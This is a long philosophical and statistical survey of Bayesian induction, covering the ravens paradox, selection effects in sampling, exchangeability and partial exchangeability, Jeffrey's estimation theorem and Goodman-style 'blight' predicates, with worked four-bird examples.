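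Something similar happens with the add-one rule. Suppose we classify four birds by whether each is a raven and whether it is black, and all 35 histograms are equally probable. The probability that there are no non-black ravens is 3/7. It rises to 4/7 when one bird turns out not to be a raven, whatever its color. The rise from 3/7 to 1/2 occurs because one fewer bird could be a counterexample. The rest comes from the add-one rule, which lowers each remaining bird's chance of being a non-black raven from 1/4 to 1/5.

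### The standard Bayesian answer

Many Bayesians accept that a white shoe supports H but argue that the support is too small to notice. They assume that someone picks an object at random from a population with far more non-black things than ravens, and that the truth of H doesn't affect the chance of picking a raven or the chance of picking a non-black thing. The second opinion in the table of four fits these assumptions. Under it, observing a non-black non-raven raises the probability of H from 0.500 to 0.502, while observing a black raven raises it to 0.667.

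Vranas shows how much depends on the assumption about non-black things. If E is the discovery that the object is a non-black non-raven,

P(H | E) = P(H) × [P(non-black | H) / P(non-black)] / P(not a raven | non-black).

Nearly all non-black things are non-ravens, so the last factor is close to 1, and the support is positive but tiny only if the ratio in brackets is almost exactly 1. In the first row of the table, H makes picking a non-black object about 0.3% less probable than it is overall, which is enough to eliminate the support.

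Vranas found almost no defense of the assumption in the literature. James Woodward defended it by arguing that learning that all masses obey the inverse square law shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how many masses there are. Richard Swinburne argued against it, claiming that learning that all ravens are black should make us expect more black things. Vranas replies that each argument will persuade only those who already accept its conclusion, and holds that a reasonable person may assign equal or unequal probabilities.

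If the number of ravens is fixed, the standard assumption implies that when more ravens are black, correspondingly fewer other things are black. Someone who thinks the color of ravens has nothing to do with the color of shoes should prefer the first row, where the white shoe gives no support.

Fitelson and Hawthorne avoid the assumption by asking only whether a black raven supports H *more* than a non-black non-raven does. Let q be the probability of picking a non-black thing divided by that of picking a raven if H is false, r the same ratio if H is true, and p the probability that a raven is black if H is false. The black raven does better exactly when

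q − (1 − p) > p × r.

In the first row of the table, q is 80.5, r is 80 and p is 0.5, so the left side of the condition is 80, the right side is 40, and the condition holds. In the last row, r is 404, so the right side is 202 and the condition fails. Fitelson and Hawthorne think that realistic background knowledge makes q and r very large and nearly equal, in which case a black raven supports H more than a white shoe does. This explains why ornithologists look at ravens, but it does not show whether white shoes support H.

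Karmon (2026), in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?*, objects that people see far more white shoes than ravens, so on the standard assumptions the tiny amounts of support add up. In the second row of the table, an observer can expect to see about 80 non-black non-ravens for every black raven. If she returns each object before picking the next, 80 non-black non-ravens raise the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.62, close to the 0.67 from one black raven. Karmon shows that the combined support from such objects is negligible only for someone who is virtually certain that if not all ravens are black, none are.

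Karmon concludes that a non-black non-raven should give no support, and that considerations about priors alone can't explain why. The first half of the argument is a good objection to the standard assumptions. The second half is less persuasive, because the prior in the first row of the table does give zero support, simply because H has no bearing on anything but ravens. Karmon answers that we need not have such a prior for every pair of properties, but a Bayesian needn't claim that the same verdict holds for every pair.

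### Does support require a link between ravens and other things?

Quiggin (2025), in *Ravens, Shoes and the Structure of Confirmation*, also uses finite populations but reaches a stricter conclusion. He argues that a non-raven can support H only if the prior contains a substantive connection between ravens and other things. In his simplest case, the world contains one raven and one shoe, whose colors are independent, so the shoe's color is no evidence about the raven's. In another, someone draws two cards from a standard deck and labels one "raven" and the other "non-raven". If the non-raven is red, the probability that the raven is black rises from 1/2 to 26/51. Quiggin's general condition is that, on average, a smaller share of non-ravens must be black if all ravens are black than if they aren't.

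This is correct when she looks at something she knows isn't a raven, and also for a random pick if she knows how many ravens there are. It fails in other cases, including one in Quiggin's own world. Suppose the raven and the shoe are each black with probability 1/2, independently, and she asks a friend to pick a non-black object at random. The friend brings the shoe. The friend was certain to bring it if the raven was black, but had an even chance of bringing the raven if neither object was black. The probability that the raven is black therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

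Even if independence blocks support for H for every fixed number of ravens and shoes, an observation can still support H when those numbers are uncertain, contrary to Quiggin's further claim. Suppose there are either one raven and three shoes or three ravens and one shoe, with equal probability, and every object is independently black with probability 1/2. The probability that all the ravens are black is 1/2 if there is one raven and 1/8 if there are three, so the initial probability of H is 0.31. If an object picked at random is a white shoe, the probability that there is only one raven rises to 3/4, because picking a shoe is three times as likely if there are three shoes. The probability of H then rises to 0.41. A black shoe would have the same effect.

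Quiggin also misdescribes some of the literature. He presents Good's example as an urn model of when non-black non-ravens give support, but Fitelson and Hawthorne report it as a case where a black raven counts *against* H. He cites a 1945 paper for Hempel's dismissal of the example, which Good didn't publish until 1967. He attributes his condition on the colors of non-ravens to Vranas, but Vranas's condition is about the chance that a randomly picked object is non-black. He writes that Fitelson and Hawthorne appeal to symmetry or exchangeability to defend priors linking the two sets of colors. Their paper contains no such defense, and their main results don't require a non-black non-raven to give any support. In *Ravens and robots* (Crooked Timber, 2026), Quiggin says he used a tool he calls "DR" to write a piece on the paradox in the format of a journal article. This may explain some of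 the errors.

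## When does it matter which individuals were observed, or how they were picked?

Suppose a reasoner initially considers every possible number of black birds equally likely. If she inspects A and B and finds both black, C has a 3/4 probability of being black. Now suppose the warden, who knows every bird's color, always shows her two black birds if there are at least two, choosing them at random from the black birds if there are more. If he shows her A and B, she sees the same two black birds, but C has only a 1/2 probability of being black.

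The difference comes from the warden's choice. If all four birds are black, he has six pairs to pick from and shows A and B with probability 1/6. If three are black, including A and B, he has three pairs and the probability is 1/3. If only A and B are black, he has to show those two.

| Description | Prior | Probability that he shows A and B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 1/5 | 1/6 | 2/60 |
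| ABCd | 1/20 | 1/3 | 1/60 |
| ABcD | 1/20 | 1/3 | 1/60 |
| ABcd | 1/30 | 1 | 2/60 |

The products sum to 6/60, and the two descriptions in which C is black contribute 3/60, so C is black with probability 1/2. She can also get this answer more quickly from the count. All she learns about the count is that it is at least 2, so counts of 2, 3 and 4 remain equally probable. Under these counts, C is black with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 respectively, which average to 1/2.

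### Ignorable selection

After any observation, the probability of a description is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that she would have observed these particular birds if the description were true. Selection is *ignorable* when this second factor is the same for every description that fits what she saw. That factor then cancels, and she can calculate as if she had decided in advance to observe A and B.

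The table shows several ways she might come to see that A and B are black. The middle columns give the probability of observing that pair under each description.

| How the pair is picked | ABCD | ABCd | ABcD | ABcd | P(C is black) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She decides on A and B in advance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A lottery picks two birds | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.75 |
| The warden shows the first two black birds in alphabetical order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
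| The first two birds come to a feeder, black ones more readily | 1/6 | 8/35 | 8/35 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| The warden shows a random pair of black birds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The warden shows the last two black birds in alphabetical order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Among the birds that haven't yet come to the feeder, each black one is twice as likely to arrive next as each one that isn't black. C and D's absence is therefore weak evidence that they are not black.

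The third row shows that a biased informant does not always spoil the inference. A warden who goes in alphabetical order shows her A and B whenever both are black, whatever the colors of C and D. But if he had shown her A and C, she would know that B is not black.

The choice of birds may also depend on colors she has already seen. Suppose she looks at A first, then at B if A is black and at D if it isn't. If A and B both turn out to be black, she would have been certain to examine them under each of the four remaining descriptions, so the plan is ignorable. The same goes for a plan to stop as soon as she has found two black birds.

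*Ignorable and informative designs in survey sampling inference* (Sugden and Smith, 1984) traces the general theory to Donald Rubin, who in 1976 treated sampling as a special case of missing data. The unexamined birds' values are missing, and the question is whether which values are missing depends on what the values are. The paper starts from a stronger condition than the one above. It requires the choice of sample to be independent of all the values, seen and unseen, given the *design variables*, which are the facts the sampler had about each individual before choosing.

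Sometimes the reasoner doesn't know how the birds were picked. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the warden used a lottery and that he deliberately showed a random pair of black birds. With a lottery, the probability of seeing A and B, both black, is 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18. With deliberate choice, it is 1/10. Seeing these two black birds therefore raises the probability of deliberate choice from 1/2 to 9/14, and C is black with probability 9/14 × 1/2 + 5/14 × 3/4, or about 0.59.

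### Ravens that nobody could have seen

In the second part of *The Relation between Induction and Probability*, Broad (1920) raised a selection problem that no sampling plan can remove. The argument from drawing counters out of a bag assumes that every counter was equally likely to be drawn. But some ravens live far from any observer and others will hatch only after the observations have ended, so they had no chance of being in the sample.

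Suppose A and B live on the near shore of the island, where the reasoner is, and C and D live on the far shore, which she can't reach. She was certain to examine A and B whatever the four colors were, so the selection is ignorable. To apply the earlier formulas to C, she also has to judge that living on the far shore is no evidence about color. Rougier also treats these as separate conditions, assuming first that the sampling process is ignorable and then that the population is exchangeable.

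Broad's observation therefore defeats only arguments that rely on random drawing. A reasoner who judges near and far ravens exchangeable doesn't need every raven to have had an equal chance of being selected. But if someone questions that judgment, she can't defend it by pointing to a random draw, and she could not have included unhatched ravens in one.

### Symmetric draws and symmetric birds

Choosing birds by lottery can make the draws exchangeable even when the birds are not. Suppose the reasoner knows that A and B are black and that C and D are not, so the birds are far from exchangeable for her. If someone draws all four in random order and announces only the colors, the draws are still exchangeable for her. Each draw is black with probability 1/2, and any two given draws are both black with probability 1/6.

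This works for any opinion about the birds. A fair lottery makes all 24 orders equally probable, whatever the colors. Swapping the first and third draws turns each order into an equally probable one, so the swap can't change the probability of any sequence of colors. In effect, the lottery averages her probability for a description over every rearrangement of the tags. The average is exchangeable and has the same count prior as her original opinion.

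For example, the reasoner in the first section gave C a probability of 0.9 of being black and D a probability of 0.5, after seeing that A and B were black. Her initial probabilities for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 black individuals are 0.0625, 0.25, 0.325, 0.25 and 0.1125.

| What she learns from the lottery | Probability that the third bird drawn is black |
|---|---|
| The first two birds drawn are black | 0.60 |
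| The first two birds drawn are A and B, and both are black | 0.70 |
| The same, and the third bird drawn is C | 0.90 |
| The same, and the third bird drawn is D | 0.50 |

The first figure depends only on her prior for the count, as if the birds were exchangeable. Once she learns the tags, her opinions about particular birds matter again. A lottery justifies the symmetry only for someone who doesn't know the tags or who thinks they carry no information.

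A reasoner can treat birds as exchangeable without a lottery, as Iglesias and colleagues stress, but whether she does depends on what she believes about them, and a mistaken belief can lead to bad predictions. Suppose an island has 500 black birds on the near shore and 500 white ones on the far shore. She wrongly treats all 1,000 as exchangeable and considers every possible number of black birds equally likely beforehand. If she examines 100 birds on the near shore, she gives each bird on the far shore a probability of 101/102 of being black. If a lottery picks the 100 from the whole island, about half will be black, and the probability she gives each unexamined bird of being black will be close to 1/2, the true proportion in the population.

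### The survey statisticians' dispute over labels

From the 1950s on, survey statisticians argued about whether the data should include which units were sampled. V. P. Godambe thought they should. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) summarizes the two results he derived from this view.

In 1955 Godambe proved that no linear unbiased estimator of a population total is best, even for a simple random sample. A linear estimator multiplies each observed value by a weight and adds the results. If the weights may depend on the individuals' labels, some set of weights gives exactly the right total for almost any particular list of values, but no single set does so for every list.

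In 1966 he showed that the likelihood of labeled data contains no information about the unsampled values. Iglesias and colleagues criticize the classical theory for this flat likelihood.

One response was to discard the labels. According to the review *Sample survey theory and methods*, H. O. Hartley and J. N. K. Rao did this in 1968, as did Richard Royall, and obtained informative likelihoods. Suppose a statistician records only that both birds in a random sample of two were black. This result is more probable when the population contains more black birds, so it favors higher counts.

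Discarding the labels makes the rest of the data more informative because it leads to the same likelihood for the count as a judgment of exchangeability. With the labels, a statistician who wants to compare counts 4 and 3 needs the probability that A and B, in particular, are among the three black birds. This probability comes from an exchangeable prior, not from the lottery, but it equals the lottery's probability that an unlabeled pair is black. Discarding the labels is therefore sensible when the judgment of exchangeability is reasonable, and otherwise it loses information.

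Debabrata Basu accepted Godambe's flat likelihood. In a 1969 paper, reprinted in *Selected Works of Debabrata Basu* (DasGupta, 2011), he proved that a sampling plan assigns the observed sample the same probability under every list of values that fits the sample. The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to those lists and rescaled to sum to 1. The reasoner found her posterior this way when she crossed out 12 of her 16 descriptions. Basu went further than Godambe and inferred that a statistician who has the data doesn't need to know what the plan was. He complained that Godambe had noticed this consequence and then looked for excuses to avoid it.

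Basu's theorem covers plans that the statistician controls, including those that depend on values already observed, but not the warden's choice, which depends on birds the reasoner hasn't seen. When he shows a random pair of black birds, the likelihood is six times as high for ABcd as for ABCD. *A New Approach to Inference in Multi-Survey Studies with Unknown Population Size* (2014) reports the same contrast in a different problem, where the likelihood for the unobserved values is not flat because the selection probabilities and the population size are both unknown and the design is not ignorable.

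*Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) retells Basu's most famous example, from 1971, in which a circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 adult elephants by weighing one. The owner wants to weigh Sambo, who was of average weight three years earlier, and multiply by 50. A statistician persuades him to hold a lottery that picks Sambo with probability 99/100 and each other elephant with probability 1/4900. The usual method for such a lottery, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, divides the measured weight by the chance of picking that elephant.

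If the lottery picks Sambo, who weighs, say, 4,000 kg, the estimate for the whole herd is about 4,040 kg. If it picks another elephant of the same weight, the estimate is 19.6 million kg. Averaged over all possible draws, the estimates equal the true total, but no single estimate is close to the 200,000 kg that the owner's method would give.

The example shows that ignoring a label that carries information is wasteful. It is a less general objection to the estimator, because the lottery's probabilities were unrelated to the elephants' weights. Thompson (1978), in *Stratified Sampling with Exchangeable Prior Distributions*, found conditions under which the same estimator is optimal. The statistician divides the population into groups (strata) and judges the values, after suitable scaling, to be exchangeable within each stratum and independent between strata. Among unbiased estimators with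 fixed sample sizes in each stratum, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator then has the smallest expected variance if each unit's chance of selection is proportional to its size.

When the likelihood is flat, only the prior connects the observed units to the unobserved ones. Ericson (1969), in *Subjective Bayesian Models in Sampling Finite Populations*, used exchangeable priors to make this connection. These priors express the opinion that the labels carry no information. He wrote that "no new principles of inference are necessary", as quoted in *On the definition of informative vs. ignorable nuisance process* (2019). In the bird example, equal count priors are enough to give C its probability of 3/4, even though the likelihood is flat.

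Some priors don't connect observed units to unobserved ones. The statistician Larry Wasserman presented a survey problem as a failure of Bayesian methods, because most units don't appear in the likelihood and their posterior equals their prior. *Bayes factors with (overly) informative priors* (2019) replies that the posterior equals the prior only because the prior treats the units as unrelated. It proposes a *hierarchical* prior, in which the units' chances come from a common distribution that is itself unknown. Each observation then gives information about the common distribution and, through it, about every other unit.

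The Bayesian answer to Godambe is logically convincing, but its result depends on how good the prior is. *Sample survey theory and methods* notes that estimators based on a model of the population can do badly in large samples if the model is wrong. The reasoner who examined only the near shore made this kind of mistake. Even Basu conceded that someone with a symmetric prior has no objection to picking a unit at random, although he would not let a field investigator make the choice, with good reason, since an investigator might choose by looking at the values, as the warden did.

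### Birds in two groups

When labels carry information, the reasoner can often keep part of the symmetry. Suppose again that A and B live on the near shore and C and D on the far shore. She has no reason to distinguish between birds on the same shore, but she thinks the two shores may differ. Her probabilities should stay the same when she swaps A with B or C with D, but they may change when she swaps A with C.

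De Finetti introduced this weaker condition, *partial exchangeability*, in 1938. Individuals are partially exchangeable with respect to a division into groups if permuting them within their groups does not change the probability of any description. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (Huttegger 2016) illustrates the condition with tosses of two different coins and with medical trials on men and women.

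The counts in the separate groups now determine the probability of a description, and the total count alone no longer does. Each shore can have 0, 1 or 2 black birds, which makes nine combinations. Their probabilities must sum to 1, so the reasoner can choose eight of them freely. She could choose four under full exchangeability and 15 with no symmetry. If she put every bird in a group of its own, the condition would not constrain her probabilities any further.

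Suppose the three possible counts on each shore are equally probable, and the two shores are independent. A is black with probability 1/2, and A and B are both black with probability 1/3. C is black with probability 1/2, independently of A. Hence

P(B is black | A is black) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3,

P(C is black | A is black) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/2.

Learning the color of A changes her opinion of its neighbor but not of the birds across the water. Even if she finds that A and B are both black, her probability that C is black stays at 1/2.

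In larger populations, ignoring the groups can produce a bad estimate. Suppose 800 birds live on the near shore and 200 on the far shore. The reasoner examines 40 birds on each shore and finds that 30 are black on the near shore and 8 on the far shore. If she applies the rule of succession to each shore separately, she expects about 591 and 42 black birds respectively, or 633 in all. If she pools the samples and treats all 1,000 birds as exchangeable, she expects about 476, because birds from the far shore make up half of her sample but only a fifth of the population.

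Rougier recommends the first method when the samples are large and the groups distinct enough that one group's sample adds practically no information about another.

### Evidence that crosses between groups

Treating the two shores as completely independent is an extreme opinion. The birds may belong to the same species and eat the same food, in which case seeing black birds on one shore should make black birds on the other more probable. The reasoner can express this by linking the priors for the two groups.

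For example, she might give a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that both shores have the same number of black birds, and otherwise treat the shores as independent. In every row of the table below, the three possible counts on each shore are equally probable beforehand, so the rows differ only in the link between the shores.

| Relation between the shores | P(B is black), given A is black | P(C is black), given A is black | P(C is black), given A and B are black |
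|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 probability of equal counts, otherwise independent | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| All four birds exchangeable, with equal count priors | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Equal counts for certain | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |

In the last row, A being black supports C being black more than it supports B being black, even though B is on A's shore and C is not. This can happen because the groups are so small. If each shore has exactly one black bird and A is black, B cannot be black, but C still has an even chance of being black.

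For long sequences, such as tosses of two coins, de Finetti proved a representation theorem like the one for full exchangeability. The probability of r heads and s tails in a particular order from the first coin, together with r′ heads and s′ tails from the second, is

∫ p^r (1 − p)^s q^r′ (1 − q)^s′ dμ(p, q),

where p and q are the coins' chances of heads and μ is a joint prior for both. If p and q are independent under μ, tosses of one coin give no information about the other. If μ makes them certain to be equal, all the tosses are exchangeable. De Finetti regarded the cases in between as reasoning by analogy from one coin to a similar one.

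Huttegger notes that this kind of influence doesn't last long. Suppose there is a 1/2 probability that the coins have the same chance of heads, and otherwise their chances are independent. In either case, all values of a chance are equally probable. After nine heads in ten tosses of the first coin, the probability that the second coin's first toss is heads rises from 0.50 to about 0.67. If the second coin then gives two heads in ten tosses, the probability of heads on its next toss is about 0.254. Without any data from the first coin, it would be 0.250.

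Rougier describes a hierarchical version for surveys, in which the groups themselves are exchangeable. Inferences about a group with a small sample can then also use data from the other groups. But the analyst has to specify several probability distributions, and Rougier thinks many will prefer to collect more data from the groups with small samples instead.

### When the analyst doesn't know the groups

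The person who analyzes a survey is often not the person who drew the sample. Sugden and Smith show that selection can be ignorable for the sampler, who knows all the design variables, but informative for an analyst who knows only some of them.

In another version of the four-bird example, the reasoner doesn't know which tags belong to which shore and considers every division into two pairs equally probable. For each shore, she considers 0, 1 and 2 black birds equally probable, independently of the other shore. All four birds are then exchangeable for her, and the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 black birds in total are 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. A visitor tells her that he examined A and B and that both are black.

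| What she knows about the visitor's choice | P(C is black) |
|---|---|
| He picked without regard to the shores | 0.60 |
| He picked both birds from the same shore | 0.50 |
| He picked one bird from each shore | 0.67 |

The visitor chose without looking at color, but how he chose still matters to her because it is evidence about whether C lives with one of the black birds. If she already knew where each bird lives, she would learn nothing more from his choice. The practical advice for samplers is to publish the design variables along with the data. Sugden and Smith find that simple random sampling is safe even without them, because it doesn't depend on any variable.

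Including the design variables in the descriptions can also restore full symmetry. Sugden and Smith mention unpublished work by Rubin in which each unit has a value and a design variable, and these pairs are exchangeable. The reasoner would start with probabilities for every complete statement of where each bird lives and what color it is, then conditionalize on the locations. Carnap would have treated the warden's knowledge of D's parents the same way.

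### Should order count as evidence?

So far, the labels have shown which group each bird belongs to. They may also give its position in a sequence, such as the order in which the birds hatched. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* (2025) that a rational person would not regard such a sequence as exchangeable.

He imagines that the first 20 outcomes of an endless series of coin flips are HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT. He would expect heads next, because the coin may well go on alternating. He would have no such expectation after THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT. But both sequences have ten heads and ten tails, so under exchangeability they are equally probable, and heads has the same probability on the next flip after either one. With equal count priors, that probability is 11/22, or 1/2.

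Even if the outcomes kept alternating for a million flips, an exchangeable reasoner would still treat the order as irrelevant, because she had ruled out learning from it before she started. Schwarz thinks that anyone without further information should be unsure whether the sequence comes from a stable chance, a fixed pattern or some dependence on earlier outcomes.

Followers of de Finetti usually reply that one can replace exchangeability with a weaker symmetry. One can treat the odd-numbered and even-numbered flips as two groups, or use *Markov exchangeability*, under which two sequences are equally probable if they begin with the same outcome and contain the same number of each kind of transition, such as heads followed by tails. The table shows the rule of succession applied both ways, first using only the flips in the same group as the one being predicted, then using only the flips that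 came straight after tails. It also includes a mixture that gives perfect alternation a probability of one in a million, split equally between starting with heads and starting with tails.

| Assumption | P(heads next) after HTHT...HT | P(heads next) after the irregular sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Odd and even flips in separate groups | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Markov exchangeable | 0.91 | 0.64 |
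| Exchangeable, mixed with a one-in-a-million chance of alternation | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The weaker symmetries work for this pattern, but each covers only some patterns. Two groups can't capture HHTHHT, which needs three. Schwarz also considers *stationarity*, which requires a run of outcomes to have the same probability wherever it occurs in the sequence. Stationarity can give positive probability to any repeating pattern, but not to one that never repeats, such as heads on exactly the prime-numbered flips. If that sequence had positive probability, every sequence made by removing flips from its start would need at least as much. There are infinitely many of these sequences, all different, so their total probability would exceed 1. Schwarz concludes that a reasonable opinion has none of these symmetries.

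He himself suggests the mixture, in which the reasoner gives some probability to a finite list of patterned sequences, more to simple patterns than to complicated ones, and treats the remaining possibilities as independent trials with an unknown chance. No chance hypothesis gives positive probability to an endless alternating sequence, so removing the patterned sequences from the chance part doesn't change its probabilities. De Finetti's theorem therefore still applies to that part, although the reasoner's opinion as a whole is not exchangeable.

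Removing the patterned sequences does make a difference in a finite population. If the reasoner removed AbCd and aBcD from an exchangeable assignment for the four birds, the descriptions with two black birds would no longer be equally probable. She can keep them, since birds may alternate by coincidence, and add the pattern as a separate hypothesis. Suppose the birds hatched in alphabetical order, and she gives probability 0.9 to the exchangeable assignment with equal count priors and 0.05 to each of the two alternating patterns. If A and C are black and B is not, the probability of a pattern rises from 0.10 to 0.40. The probability that D is black is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, compared with 0.60 under exchangeability alone.

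The mixture resembles the earlier remedy for generalizations, which reserved some prior probability for "all the birds are black". In both cases, the initial weight has to come from outside the sample. Schwarz's objection counts more against the view that reason requires exchangeability than against de Finetti's view that it is a personal judgment one may decline to make.

Drawing individuals at random can make it easier to accept that they are exchangeable. If the reasoner draws birds by lottery and records only their colors, an alternating series of colors is a coincidence, whatever order the birds hatched in. A fixed plan does not protect against patterns in the population. Suppose 1,000 birds nest in a line along the shore, alternating between black and white. If she examines every second nest, starting with a black bird, all 500 birds in her sample are black, and the rule of succession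 gives each of the others a probability of 501/502 of being black, although they are all white. The selection was ignorable because she chose the nests without regard to color, but she was wrong to treat neighboring nests as exchangeable.

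## Does exchangeability justify expecting the unobserved to resemble the observed?

David Hume raised the problem of induction in 1739 and restated it in 1748, when he asked what reasoning takes us from the bread that has nourished us so far to the expectation that the next loaf will too. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* sets out his argument as a dilemma. The inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, an assumption often called the Uniformity Principle. Pure reasoning can't prove this principle, because we can imagine without contradiction that the course of nature changes. Experience can't support it either, because any argument from past cases to future ones already relies on it. Hume concluded that our expectations come from custom rather than reason.

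We can imagine that the next loaf will poison us, but pure reasoning might still show that this is improbable. The reasoner who has seen that A and B are black derives a probability of 3/4 that C is black from the probability axioms, together with exchangeability and equal count priors. Her argument therefore rests on pure reasoning only if reason alone supports those two assumptions.

### De Finetti's appeal to consistency

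De Finetti answers that someone who judges past and future cases exchangeable would be inconsistent if she did not let past frequencies guide her predictions. Zabell calls this a "coherence explanation of induction". The idea came from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had explained why a roulette wheel gives equally probable outcomes. Almost any opinion about how hard someone will spin the wheel leads to nearly the same probabilities for where it stops. Similarly, people who start with very different opinions about the proportion of black birds will nearly agree after a large enough sample.

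Zabell considers this one of the few times that a deep problem of philosophy has yielded to direct attack. His claim that our predictions will be inductive "whatever our prior beliefs" is too strong. The three reasoners in the table all regard the birds in a large population as exchangeable, and all see samples in which 70% are black. The third is certain that the birds are like tosses of a coin whose chance of "black" is either 0.5 or 0.6, and initially considers the two equally probable.

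| Prior | Next bird black, after 7 of 10 | After 70 of 100 | After 700 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All counts equally probable | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Carnap's rule with λ = 20 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Chance is 0.5 or 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The third reasoner's prediction will never go above 0.60, because she gave no weight to proportions near 0.7. The second reaches 0.70, but needs a larger sample than the first to outweigh her initial opinion. In a finite population, a reasoner can give every count some probability and still learn nothing from a sample about the unobserved individuals. This happens if she makes all descriptions equally probable, because then no sample changes her prediction.

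Henderson suggests that exchangeability is a natural way to formalize Hume's principle that the past resembles the future. If so, Hume can ask what justifies exchangeability, just as he asked what justifies the principle. Henderson thinks that empirical assumptions enter through the prior, and that the calculation clarifies what induction relies on but does not prove it a priori. This seems right, except that exchangeability is weaker than Hume's principle, because it allows the reasoner to expect no resemblance.

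### Jeffrey's estimation theorem

Jeffrey thought de Finetti overlooked a simpler answer. Jeffrey's *Probabilism and Induction* uses *estimates*, which are averages weighted by probability. An estimate need not be a possible value, so 2.4 can be a sensible estimate of how many children someone has. If X is 1 when a bird is black and 0 when it is not, the estimate of X is the probability that the bird is black.

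Suppose someone knows that the average of X_1, ..., X_n is x, and that her estimates of X_1, ..., X_(n+m) are all equal. Jeffrey's theorem is that her estimate of the average of the last m quantities must be x. The proof takes three steps:

1. She is certain that the average of the first n quantities is x, so her estimate of that average is x.
2. An estimate of an average equals the average of the separate estimates, so her estimates of the first n quantities average x.
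3. All her estimates are equal, so each of them is x, including those of the last m quantities. Her estimate of their average is therefore x too.

Jeffrey gives the example of guessing a person's weight. The guesser finds ten people who seem similar to that person in the relevant respects and weighs them together on a large platform scale. If their total weight is 1,600 pounds, she estimates that the eleventh person weighs 160 pounds. She must not learn the ten individual weights, unless they are all the same, because learning different weights would make her estimates for the ten differ.

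She can also estimate how accurate her guess is. Suppose a helper tells her that the ten squared weights average 25,700, and she judges the eleventh person similar in this respect too. She then estimates the squared error as 25,700 − 160² = 100, or a typical error of about ten pounds.

Jeffrey's argument needs neither a count prior nor conditionalization. When de Finetti used the law of large numbers, he assumed equal estimates for all the quantities, and also for all their squares and for the products of all pairs. According to Jeffrey, he did so because he wanted to represent every opinion by a definite probability function. Jeffrey lets an opinion consist of a few constraints, such as the equality of some estimates, that many probability functions satisfy.

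The weakness is that the estimates must be equal *after* she learns the average. By then she estimates 160 pounds for each person on the scale, so saying that her estimate for the eleventh person is the same is just saying that it is 160 pounds.

Equal estimates beforehand are not enough, because they may stop being equal once the reasoner learns about the sample. In the earlier example of four birds, learning how many of A, B and C are black gives her information about those three that she doesn't have about D. The theorem is valid, but its condition already assumes the step from observed to unobserved that Hume questioned.

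Jeffrey anticipated the objection that he begs the question. He replied that the critic accepts a scale reading of 132 pounds as information but dismisses the judgment that two people weigh about the same as mere opinion. Someone who reads a scale also forms an opinion, he argued, though a very confident one. Reading scales and judging builds are both learned skills, and he thought they differed only in that more people can read scales.

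The critic may answer that, on this view, people can adopt any estimate they like. Jeffrey compares this objection to saying that everything is permitted if God is dead. Picking an arbitrary number violates no law of logic, but it is hard to believe a number one has picked that way.

This is a good reply to the worry that subjectivism permits wishful thinking, but a weaker reply to Hume. We consider someone skilled at judging weights because her past judgments were accurate, so trusting her next one is an induction. Jeffrey also accepts that a surprise can undermine the judgment of similarity. If she thought that both people weighed between 155 and 175 pounds and the first turns out to weigh 120, she may stop treating them as alike, though the theorem includes no rule for when she should.

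### Blight and whack

Nobody should expect unobserved birds to resemble observed ones in every respect. As Jeffrey remarks, they differ in whether they have been observed. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say which respects matter. He called a thing "grue" if someone observes it before a certain time and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald observed before that time is both green and grue, which fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second generalization implies that the remaining emeralds are blue.

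Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction* (2022), applies this to exchangeability. He calls a raven "blight" if it is one of the first 100 and black, or a later one and white. He calls it "whack" if it is one of the first 100 and white, or a later one and black.

Of the four birds, let A and B each count as "blight" if black, and C and D each count as "blight" if not black. No bird changes color, and anyone who sees that A and B are black also sees that both are blight. Suppose one reasoner assigns equal probability to every possible number of black birds, and another does the same for blight birds. Each then treats the birds as exchangeable with respect to the property she uses.

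| Description | Blight birds | Prior with equal black counts | Prior with equal blight counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | A, B | 1/5 | 1/30 |
| ABCd | A, B, D | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| ABcD | A, B, C | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| ABcd | A, B, C, D | 1/30 | 1/5 |

After seeing A and B, both reasoners apply the same rule of succession to the same evidence. The first concludes that C is black with probability 3/4. The second concludes that C is blight with probability 3/4, and therefore black with probability only 1/4.

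Schwarz writes that someone with exchangeable beliefs about blight does not have exchangeable beliefs about black. There are a few exceptions, but they don't help. If we take any description in which neither A nor C is black and make both black, A becomes blight and C stops being blight, so the number of blight birds stays the same while the number of black birds rises by two. Someone with exchangeable beliefs about both black and blight must consider the two descriptions equally probable.

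By repeating this argument, we find that the probability of a description can depend only on whether the number of black birds is even or odd. Every unseen bird then has a probability of 1/2 of being black until only one is left. The same is true in a population of any size. So anyone who hopes to learn about the next bird from earlier ones has to choose between the two symmetries.

Someone who starts with "blight" and "whack" would define "black" as "A or B and blight, or C or D and whack". "Black" would then look just as artificial to her as "blight" looks to us, which is a reply to the obvious objection that "blight" is artificial because its definition mentions particular birds. *The Problem of Induction*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article that Henderson's replaced, reports that Goodman gave this reply to the same objection about "grue".

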